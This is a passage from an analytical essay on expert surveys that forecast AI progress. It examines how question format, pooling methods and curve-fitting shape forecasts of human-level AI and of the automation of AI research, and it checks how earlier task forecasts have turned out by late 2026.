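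Labour economists do not usually separate a job from its tasks in this way. Epoch AI cites David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", which would include settling a disagreement between colleagues. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, represent an occupation as a set of tasks. They asked 156 experts to rate how far existing technology could automate particular tasks, and used the 4,599 ratings to estimate how automatable about 2,000 work activities were. Activities that involved reasoning and making decisions, or coordinating and managing people, were less likely than others to be automatable.

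Goal-setting and coordination are hard parts of a job, but they are on the list of tasks. The gap between the dates is therefore a mistake unless respondents had a narrower idea of a task than labour economists do. The former employee thinks something like this is the most likely explanation.

Responsibility is harder to count as a task. A hospital may want a surgeon whom it can discipline and a patient can sue, even if a machine operates just as well. The survey told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, but its only example was jury service, and some respondents may not have applied the exception to legal responsibility. This could lead them to give later dates for automating surgeons and chief executives. Responsibility matters much less for AI researchers, because the results of their experiments don't depend on who signs the paper.

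How people combine the parts of a job also matters. Duckworth and colleagues score an occupation by averaging its activities, weighted by importance, and say the right method is a question for further research. If respondents averaged tasks in a similar way, they would have dated "every task" by the typical task, even though the definition depends on the last task to be automated. Naming the hardest job would have made this shortcut difficult for the FAOL group.

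Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. Epoch AI gives the example of secretaries and software engineers, occupations that technology has transformed but not eliminated. Workers move to the tasks that remain, and those tasks become more important. A respondent might picture the AI researcher of 2070 doing whatever machines still cannot do, and so give a very late date for full automation of the occupation. The definition of HLMI also covers those new tasks, but a respondent who pictured only today's tasks would give a much earlier date for HLMI.

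To test whether respondents think a job is more than its tasks, AI Impacts could list the parts of AI research, including choosing the question and deciding when to abandon a project. It could ask the same people when machines will do everything on the list and when they will do the job. If the two dates matched, the late date for the job of AI researcher would be due more to how respondents read "task" than to anything special about research. If respondents still put the job decades later, they would have to be counting something the list left out, and AI Impacts could ask them what.

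## Whether separate dates can show which comes first

Even if every respondent had read "task" and "occupation" exactly as AI Impacts intended, a reader would still have only two separate forecasts, one for the automation of AI research and one for human-level AI, made by two groups of people who never considered which would come first. To infer an order, the reader has to choose an answer format, merge hundreds of individual curves into one for each milestone, and compare the results. The choice of format and the method of merging can each shift a date by decades. The comparison gives only a minimum for the probability that one milestone comes first, and that minimum may be zero.

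### The same milestone, 17 or 34 years away

In 2023, a random half of respondents got the fixed-probabilities question and put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. The other half got the fixed-years question, with the same definition of HLMI, and put it 34 years away, in 2057. The format alone therefore doubled the number of years. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the format effect does not explain the move towards earlier dates between the two surveys.

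The effect also appears for a single job. Adamczewski found that about 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities expected the chance of automating retail salespeople to reach 50% within 20 years. Among those given fixed years, the median answer for 20 years was exactly 50%, so about half gave 50% or less.

His reanalysis also prints the median raw answers for both measures of human-level AI, before anyone has fitted a curve to them:

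| Question (2023) | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

At the 10% level, the two formats give similar answers for FAOL, 40 years in one and 50 in the other, but they diverge at higher probabilities. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities question assumes there is a year by which the milestone is 90% likely to have arrived, and respondents who doubt this can reject it only by writing "never" or a huge number. In the fixed-years format, they can enter 0% for all three horizons, and at least 15% of the FAOL respondents gave 0% even for the 50-year horizon. This is a guess, and it would not explain the result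 for retail salespeople, since few respondents doubted that machines would be able to do that job.

HLMI comes before FAOL in both formats, in every row where the two columns can be compared. In the fixed-years format, HLMI has a higher chance within 40 years than FAOL has within 50. Even the later of the two HLMI dates (34 years) is well before the earlier FAOL date (70 years).

The size of the gap between the two milestones is much less certain. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0%, 2% and 10%, so the 50% year for someone who gave those answers comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond them. A gamma curve that passes close to the three answers reaches 50% after about 155 years, three times the longest horizon in the question. A curve that assumes the same chance in every year, and also gives 10% within 50 years, takes about 330 years. For half of the FAOL respondents,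 the 50% year therefore depends heavily on the family of curves the researchers chose.

### AI researcher in each format

The 2016 medians put automation of the AI researcher job after HLMI in both question formats, but by very different margins. In the fixed-years half, the median chance within 20 years was ten times as high for HLMI as for AI researcher. In the fixed-probabilities half, the medians were only ten years apart, at 40 years for HLMI and 50 for AI researcher.

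In 2016, 97 people answered the question about all occupations, so the job figures in each format probably come from about 50 people. People answer such questions in round numbers, and 40 and 50 are neighbouring round numbers, so the gap could have closed if a few people had answered differently.

Mixing the formats reverses the order. A respondent who gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years would, at a constant yearly chance, reach 50% after about 78 years, long after the 50 years that the other half of respondents gave for AI researcher. Comparing dates from two surveys that used different formats could therefore give the wrong order even if both surveys were carefully done.

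No one has yet made this comparison for 2023. Running Adamczewski's open code on each format separately would show whether the date for AI researcher is still later than the date for HLMI in both. If it were later in only one, the pooled order would depend on weighting the formats equally.

### Merging people who disagree

Grace and colleagues merge the individual curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If five respondents give a milestone a 0%, 0%, 2%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving by 2060, the mean is 31% and the median is 2%. Changing the two highest answers would change the mean, but the median would stay at 2% whether both were 3% or 100%.

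The mean and median are close when respondents are spread fairly evenly. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6% and the median was 50%. The gap was larger for FAOL, with a mean of 24.7% and a median of 10% within 50 years, and a mean of 12.3% and a median of 2% within 20 years.

The answers about FAOL are far more polarised than those about HLMI. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves show a very low probability of FAOL and a small group show a high one. By the end of the century, the curves form the two clusters described earlier. By 2500, most respondents consider FAOL almost certain, but enough disagree to keep the mean well below the median. The answers about HLMI never split like this. The pooled 50% for FAOL around 2110 therefore mostly comes from averaging two groups that are each fairly sure but disagree, and few individuals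 would give a probability near 50% for that year.

The order of two milestones in pooled dates can depend on whether the answers are pooled by mean or by median. Suppose three respondents give one milestone a 5%, 10% and 95% chance by some year, and each gives another milestone 30%. The first milestone is ahead on the mean, at 37% against 30%, but behind on the median, at 10% against 30%. The survey's jobs and tasks could differ in this way. Adamczewski found that, for AI researcher and the other milestones he checked, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. Switching to the median would therefore bring the 50% year forward if the curves cross below 50%, and push it back if they cross above 50%.

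Pooling dates can also reverse the order in which most respondents expect two milestones. Imagine ten respondents who are all certain of their dates. Six expect machines to automate AI research exactly five years before HLMI, and their dates for research are 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080. The other four expect HLMI in 2030 and think machines will never replace AI researchers. With pooling by the mean, the 50% year is the first year by which five of the ten expect the milestone, which is 2035 for HLMI and 2070 for research. The pooled dates would suggest that AI researchers expect HLMI 35 years before the automation of their own job, although six of the ten expect research to be automated first.

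Taking the mean of the years does not work. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, which could result from fewer than one respondent in a hundred answering "never" if each such answer were recorded as 100 million years. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because the median of the years gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities, but he says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

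Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasting researchers recommend. It gives more weight to extreme answers than an ordinary mean does. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to about 1.0%. But so many of the respondents' fitted curves are at 0% or 100% in any given year that the geometric mean jumps to one extreme or the other. After capping the extreme values so that he could use it, Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every answer below 10% were 10% and every answer above 90% were 90%. That is a strange way to treat respondents whom the survey had asked specifically about a 10% and a 90% chance.

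*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, separates two kinds of uncertainty that a pooled ESPAI curve combines. It found that 49% of the total variation in its experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. A pooled probability of 50% can come from either kind. If it comes from individual uncertainty, a typical respondent cannot tell which of two milestones will come first. If it comes from disagreement, most respondents may be quite sure of the order, but the pooled curves don't show which order each of them expects.

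### Curves that miss the answers

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers. The typical fit is acceptable, but Adamczewski found more than 15% of fits extremely poor. The fitting method tends to match two of the answers and miss the third, usually the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%, which overstates the respondent's odds by a factor of 777.

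The cause is the measure of error. Least squares counts a miss of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 95%, although moving from 95% to 100% means going from a small doubt to none. Adamczewski tried log loss, which penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily, and then a family of curves flexible enough to pass through all three answers. Neither change moved the pooled curves much.

This is reassuring about the published 50% years, but less so about questions that depend on an individual's fitted curves. Comparing the raw answers in the public data is a better way to check whether a person's own dates for two jobs are in a coherent order, because it avoids fitting errors.

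### Three curves and a six-year discrepancy

The table gives the years when the pooled curves for 2023 reach 20%, 50% and 80%. The HLMI and FAOL rows use the original method, and the combined row is the single forecast Adamczewski recommends.

| Curve | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
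| HLMI and FAOL combined | median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate ones, because the methods differ. In that year the HLMI curve is below 80% and the FAOL curve is below 50%, so a mean of the two with equal weights would be below 65%. The combined forecast is higher because it uses a median, which largely ignores how low the most doubtful forecasts are. Around 2048, the combined forecast is lower than a mean of the two curves would be, at 20% instead of about 35%.

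HLMI comes before FAOL at every level in the table. The gap grows from 20 years at the 20% level to more than seven centuries at the 80% level, but the 80% figure reflects the respondents who answered "never" more than it reflects how long automation would take.

Adamczewski's date for FAOL is 2110, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116 using what should be the same method. He does not explain the difference. He wrote new code because the old analysis was a set of notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. The most likely cause is small differences in how the two versions clean the data or fit the curves. The FAOL curve is also so flat that a small difference in probability shifts the date by years. It takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, so a six-year gap corresponds to a difference of about three points at most. The date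 for HLMI, whose curve is much steeper, is 2047 in both analyses.

Adamczewski's combined curve treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same event and merges both groups' answers with equal weight. He combined them because most readers never see the later FAOL forecast. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported either date, with six giving only HLMI and one giving both. The combined date of 2073 may well be a fairer one-line summary than the HLMI date of 2047, but merging the answers removes the survey's only information about whether "every task" comes before "every occupation". The combined curve also doesn't include a separate forecast for AI researcher.

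### What two dates leave open

Even perfect curves would not settle the order. Let $F_{\text{HLMI}}(t)$ be the chance that HLMI has arrived by year $t$, and $F_{\text{research}}(t)$ the chance that AI research has become automatable by then. The futures in which HLMI has arrived by year $t$ divide into those where AI research is also automatable and those where it is not. The futures where both have happened cannot be more likely than the automation of research alone, so

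$$P(\text{HLMI by } t \text{, research not by } t) \;\ge\; F_{\text{HLMI}}(t) - F_{\text{research}}(t).$$

If HLMI has arrived by a given year and AI research has not yet been automated, HLMI came first. The probability that HLMI comes first is therefore at least the largest amount by which the HLMI curve exceeds the research curve in any year. If the HLMI curve is never above the research curve, this lower bound is zero.

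The raw answers of the fixed-years half give a minimum for the chance that HLMI comes before FAOL, without any curve-fitting. The mean chance of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6%. The mean chance of FAOL within 50 years was 24.7%, so it cannot have been higher than that within 40. On average, respondents therefore gave at least about a 30% chance that in 40 years machines will be able to do every task but some occupation will not yet be fully automatable. This assumes that the group asked about HLMI and the group asked about FAOL would have answered alike, which is reasonable because respondents were assigned at random.

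That floor does not apply to AI research, which could be automated long before the last occupation is. Its curve would then lie closer to the HLMI curve.

The 2016 medians for AI research give different floors for the probability that HLMI comes first, depending on the question format. Someone with the median fixed-years view on both questions would give HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years and AI researcher a 10% chance within 50, so the floor is 20%. Someone with the median fixed-probabilities view would reach 50% for HLMI after 40 years and 50% for AI researcher after 50. Their probability for AI researcher at year 40 could be anything up to 50%, so these two dates guarantee almost nothing. The floor could be 1% or 40%, depending on how steeply that probability rises between years 40 and 50.

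In 2023 the pooled chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50%, and what remains is to estimate the chance that AI research is automatable by then. A curve with the same chance in every year fits the lower half of both pooled curves well. It puts HLMI at 21% in 2031 and FAOL at 20% in 2051, when both should be 20%. Applying this shape to AI researcher gives the following floors for HLMI coming first:

| If the 50% year for AI researcher is | Chance of automation by 2047 | Floor for HLMI coming first |
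|---|---|---|
| 2051 | 45% | 5% |
| 2070 | 30% | 20% |
| 2115 | 17% | 33% |

Even if the date for AI researcher is close to the latest that the published figures allow, the survey's dates are compatible with any probability that HLMI comes first, from about a third to certainty.

An example with round numbers shows how this can happen. Two forecasters each consider three futures equally likely:

| Future | Forecaster A: HLMI | Forecaster A: AI research | Forecaster B: HLMI | Forecaster B: AI research |
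|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2065 |
| Two | 2045 | 2050 | 2045 | 2035 |
| Three | 2060 | 2065 | 2060 | 2050 |

Forecasters A and B both give HLMI a one-third chance of arriving in each of 2030, 2045 and 2060, and the automation of AI research a one-third chance in each of 2035, 2050 and 2065. So they would give the same answers to the ESPAI questions, including a 50% year of 2045 for HLMI and 2050 for AI research. But A is certain that HLMI comes first, while B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that AI research is automated first.

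Neither A nor B needs a strange view of the world. A thinks that once machines can do every separate task, they will take about five more years to be able to do a whole research job. B thinks automated research will probably come first and lead to HLMI ten years later, but that machines might instead master separate tasks early while people go on running AI research for decades. The formula gives a minimum of one third for the probability that HLMI comes first, since the probability of reaching each milestone by 2030 is 33% for HLMI and zero for automated research. B's probability that HLMI comes first is exactly one third, so no other method based on these dates could give a higher minimum. If each milestone had twenty equally likely dates instead of three, with each HLMI date still slightly earlier than the matching research date, B's probability that research comes first could reach 95%.

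A and B differ in how they expect the two milestones to depend on each other. If automating research brings about HLMI, the futures where research is automated early are mostly the ones where HLMI arrives early, and research is automated first. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe is a claim about this dependence, which separate dates for the two milestones don't show.

Both forecasters need a looser idea of human-level AI or a broader idea of a job than ESPAI's definitions suggest. If a job consists only of tasks, the left-hand side of the formula is zero in every year, and any positive lower bound from the pooled answers measures how far respondents departed from those definitions.

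### The 23% in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey needs to ask directly which comes first, and a dispute in late 2025 showed how much can go wrong even with a question designed for the purpose. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

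The panel survey asked respondents to predict the share of a future vote rather than the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In an exchange under the post, the critic gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will say so or almost none will, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer close to 100%.

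The relation between the share and the probability can be written out. Let $p$ be a forecaster's chance that progress turns out to be rapid, $s$ the share of panelists who would say "rapid" if it did, and $u$ the share who would say "rapid" even if it did not. A forecaster who reports the average share they expect will answer

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,u .$$

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 17% to claim it if it doesn't, would answer about 23%. So would someone who gives it a 30% chance and expects shares of 70% and 3%, or someone who rules it out but expects 23% of the panel to claim it anyway. The answer equals the probability only if the panel would be unanimous and right.

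A member of the institute's team replied, defending the original presentation. Asking what the panel will later say relies on a crowd's judgement and gives the question an outcome the institute can score, so it can reward accurate forecasters. The team accepted that the report should have said "best matching" and explained its method, and the institute had changed the text by early December 2025. The revised version says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will describe the world as closest to the rapid scenario.

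The post's first complaint was that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and no other scenario describes less progress. Respondents who expected AI to stall had to choose it anyway, and the range of scenarios may have pushed everyone's answers towards faster progress. The team member replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

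The critic also cited ESPAI's 69-year gap between tasks and occupations as evidence of how far wording can move an answer. The team member agreed that framing matters but said it is reasonable to dispute whether tasks and occupations are the same thing. The correction to the report clarified what the 23% referred to, but not what the panelists had meant by it. Some may have read the question as the report first described it and given their own probability of rapid progress, and the published average does not separate those answers from predictions of the vote.

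## How the surveys' forecasts about research tasks have turned out

Old forecasts can show whether respondents are good at ordering events, although pooled dates cannot show which order they have in mind. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that respondents expected many narrow tasks to become feasible within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable the experts were. That decade ended in June 2026. If machines mastered the tasks in roughly the order respondents gave, the late date they gave for automating the job of AI researcher deserves some trust. If machines mastered research tasks long before the physical work that respondents expected sooner, that late date may be part of a wider mistake.

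### When a task counts as done

A task counts as feasible once a leading laboratory could build the system within a year, so a public demonstration proves that the task is feasible, and it probably has been for some months. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible, because a laboratory may be able to build the system but have no reason to. AI companies gain a lot from showing that their systems are good at mathematics and programming, and very little from building a machine that wires houses. Judging feasibility by demonstrations will therefore make research tasks seem to become feasible earlier, relative to wiring, than they do under the definition.

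The tasks also differ in how often a machine has to succeed. It needs to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics only once, even if it fails many times first and mathematicians then take months to check the proof. The theorem task requires it to succeed "routinely and autonomously", so one proof would complete the first task but achieve little of the second. The paper-writing task falls between the two, since AI Impacts ruled out human help but did not specify how many attempts the machine may have.

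### The first six and a half years

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged which of the first wave's 32 tasks AI had achieved by February 2023, counting only those publicly demonstrated. Because a task counts as "feasible" if a laboratory could build the system within a year, he compared the outcomes with what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest horizon in the other format was ten years. By his count, AI had achieved ten tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and respondents had expected about nine.

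He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where the outcome is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}(p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19. When Levermore lengthened or shortened all their waiting times by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27, so respondents had the overall pace about right. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would move fastest.

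Comparing the respondents' forecasts with a random shuffle makes them look better than they were. Levermore tried only one shuffle, and his published counts imply that the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who knew in advance that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, but not which ones, would give every task a 31% chance and score 0.215. The respondents' score was only about 12% better than that. The true margin is probably wider, because Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability on the questionnaire, which he acknowledges is unfair to the respondents.

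His figures can also be used to test whether respondents ranked the tasks in the right order. After rounding, every forecast is 10%, 50% or 90%, and only two sets of outcomes fit both his counts and his score. In the first, five of the eight tasks given at least an even chance had happened, along with five of the other 24. In the second, six of the eight had happened, along with four of the 24. Pairing each task that had happened with each one that had not gives 220 pairs. Under the first set of outcomes, respondents had ranked the right task as likelier in 98 pairs and the wrong one in 15. Under the second, they had done so in 120 and 14. The remaining pairs were ties. Either way, respondents were right more than six times as often as they were wrong.

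Respondents showed real skill at ordering the tasks, but over a short period and mostly on tasks that have little to do with research. They had expected machines to take decades to do well in the Putnam competition or prove publishable theorems, so machines' failure to do either by early 2023 counted in their favour. Levermore also found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than respondents expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. He warns that some of his judgements were subjective, and that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

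### Where the tasks stand in late 2026

The table gives the year in which the pooled forecast reached 50%. Grace and colleagues plotted the 2022 dates for the older tasks but did not list them, and AI Impacts did not add seven of the 39 tasks until 2023. The entries in the last two columns are judgements, and a stricter or more lenient reader could judge several of them differently.

| Task or job | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Status | Evidence |
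|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2050 | plotted only | by 2033 | done | fairly strong, though a company ran the test |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 2059 | plotted only | 2045 | claimed | many manuscripts, not independently verified |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | not asked | not asked | 2050 | claimed | not independently verified |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | not asked | not asked | 2035 | probably done | indirect |
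| Run a study and write a conference paper | not asked | not asked | 2042 | not shown | one workshop paper, two failed attempts |
| Fine-tune a language model | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | almost certainly done | indirect but strong |
| Build a payment site | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | probably done | indirect |
| Fold laundry at a shop worker's speed | 2022 | plotted only | by 2033 | not shown | slower demonstrations |
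| Wire a new house | not asked | not asked | 2040 | not shown | no known demonstration |
| Truck driver (whole job) | 2027 | after 2027 | after 2027 | partly done | driverless runs on a few routes |
| Retail salesperson (whole job) | 2031 | after 2031 | after 2031 | not shown | no known system for the whole job |

The Putnam competition is the clearest case. In November 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, a total that hardly any human contestant has ever reached. This is weaker evidence than an independently marked score on a new exam, because DeepSeek reported the result itself and the problems had been public for almost a year. But it fits a broader rise in AI scores on hard mathematics. Epoch AI records that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check,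 rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025.

Machines therefore reached this milestone about nine and a half years after the first survey, whose respondents had forecast a 50% chance of it within 33.8 years. That is a large miss, but respondents had not ruled out such an early date. If the chance of success had been the same in every year, their forecast would imply about an 18% chance within nine and a half years. One such miss is only weak evidence of bias in the forecasts, but several in the same direction would be stronger.

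Whether the other two mathematics tasks have been achieved depends on claims by OpenAI. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This check rules out errors in the argument, but it cannot show that the formal statement matches the intended theorem or that a top journal would publish the result. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and the manuscripts had not been independently verified when they came out.

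The same model is behind a claim OpenAI made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. If mathematicians confirm that the model has solved the prize problem, AI will have completed in 2026 a task that the 2023 respondents expected it to complete in 2050. The task requires only one success, and extensive human checking afterwards would not disqualify the result.

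Even if only one manuscript in twenty were good enough for a top journal, there would be 36 of them, which would look fairly routine. But the theorem task also requires the model to work "autonomously", "including generating the theorems". If people chose the questions, or picked the best results from a much larger set, this shows that the model can prove theorems, but not that it can find ones worth proving. Respondents in 2023 forecast 2045 for this task, which may still be much too late even if this particular model doesn't meet the conditions.

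Writing machine learning papers is the research task closest to the respondents' own work, and the evidence that machines can do it is weaker. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading conference. The system did more than the survey's task requires by choosing its own question, but its paper met a lower standard, because workshops generally accept weaker papers than the main conference does.

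Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test much closer to the survey's wording. In two case studies, they gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

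Two rejections are weak evidence that machines cannot write an acceptable paper. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so two ordinary human papers would both be rejected more than half the time ($0.75^2 \approx 56\%$). The original authors may also have been harder to please than conference reviewers, because they had already thought about the question for months. The division between engineering and the rest of the work is more informative. Agents that can do all the engineering for a new study can probably do it for an old one, since the design and results are already published and nobody has to judge whether the replication was worth doing. The replication task may well be feasible now.

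The evidence on the remaining two software tasks is indirect, but it strongly suggests that AI can now do both. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. By the end of 2025 the best model had averaged 1.13, although Epoch AI notes that the evaluation covered only five of the seven problems. The survey's fine-tuning task is easier in that any improvement on the chosen benchmark counts, but harder in that the AI gets only one sentence of instructions. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI. Those companies could very probably have AI build the survey's payment site, though security flaws would be easy to miss.

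Progress on physical work has been slower. Robots fold clothes in company demonstrations, but the survey's standard is matching the speed and quality of the median shop employee. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but that is far short of doing a truck driver's whole job, on every road and in all weather, more cheaply than people do. The dates forecast in the 2016 survey for truck drivers and shop workers have not passed yet, so respondents could still be right about them.

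### Counting the pairs

A forecast about which of two tasks AI will be able to do first can be checked as soon as AI can do one of them. In the 2016 survey, respondents put the two mathematics tasks 19 to 37 years later than folding laundry, truck driving and retail sales, which gives six pairs to check. In the 2023 survey, they gave later dates for writing a conference paper, proving theorems and solving an old problem than for laundry, truck driving, retail sales and house wiring, which gives twelve pairs.

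| Wave | Pairs with the research task forecast later | Research task came first | Physical or service task came first | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Both, if OpenAI's mathematics claims hold | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 |

There is no pair in which respondents expected the research task to be automated first but the physical task was automated first instead. Respondents in 2023 got some orders right. They expected machines to win the Putnam and fine-tune a language model well before they could wire a house. Machines have done the first two, or almost certainly have, but not the third.

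The count contains very little independent information, although it looks one-sided. All three settled pairs from 2016 involve the Putnam competition, so they reflect the same surprise. Even if OpenAI's claims hold, the 14 pairs would come from a couple of advances in mathematics and slow progress in robotics.

Two of the three settled pairs are also unfair to the respondents, because they compare a narrow task, which a machine may do at any cost, with an occupation, which it must do more cheaply than people. The only settled pair from 2016 that compares two narrow tasks is the Putnam competition and folding laundry, and its result is the most open to dispute. Robots were already folding clothes in 2024. If one of the best laboratories could have brought them up to a shop worker's speed within a year of trying, laundry was feasible before the Putnam result, and respondents had that pair in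 the right order. In that case, and if OpenAI's claims are accepted, the table's last row would show ten pairs in the wrong order, five in the right order and three still open.

Comparing house wiring with the research tasks will give better evidence, because these tasks share one standard and respondents dated all of them in the 2023 survey. Respondents put wiring at 2040, two years before paper-writing and ten before the old mathematics problem. Both gaps are small compared with how much respondents disagree, so the forecasts would not be badly wrong if the order were reversed. The error would be larger if machines could do all the research tasks in the 2020s but wiring only in the 2040s.

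That result would bear on whether research is automated before human-level AI, because HLMI also requires machines to do manual work such as wiring. Respondents who expected research tasks to be among the last automated would have had no reason to expect a long period in which machines could do research but not manual work. However, the pairs cover only narrow tasks, so they cannot test the forecast for the whole job of AI researcher.

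### What respondents changed between 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third waves, and the changes in the forecasts show what respondents learned from them. Grace and colleagues took the half of each sample that was given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and compared the trimmed means of the years given for 50%.

| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 | Range of uncertainty |
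|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Putnam competition | 2.9 | 4.9 later to 10.8 earlier |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | 3.4 later to 4.7 earlier |
| Publishable theorems | 0.1 later | 7.4 later to 7.2 earlier |
| Truck driver | 0.1 later | 2.7 later to 2.4 earlier |

Respondents moved the date for automating their own job, AI research, much more than the dates for the other three named jobs. This suggests that they were paying attention, but the date for whichever job they picked as among the last to be automated moved even more. Their date for proving theorems did not move, and it is now the forecast most likely to turn out far too late. It is odd to expect AI research to be automated two decades sooner than previously forecast, but mathematical research no sooner. Some of the difference may be noise,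 since each comparison rests on a small share of the sample.

The survey method also tends to make the published dates too late for tasks that machines have only just mastered or are about to master, even if most respondents know the state of the art. AI Impacts asked about all 32 older tasks in every wave, whether or not anyone thought machines could already do them. The gamma curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so the pooled date for any task must lie in the future. By Levermore's count, machines could do ten of the tasks by February 2023, yet that October the pooled forecast still put all ten in the future.

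### How other forecasters have done

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers rather than conference authors to forecast AI results for 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI reviewed how the forecasts turned out. About three-quarters of the forecasters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI, defined almost exactly as in ESPAI, by 2030.

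| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the two benchmarks closest to research. It was too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters did worse on outcomes outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annual revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

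People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it. Short-term accuracy, including that of the ESPAI respondents on narrow tasks, is therefore limited evidence about whose long-term dates to believe.

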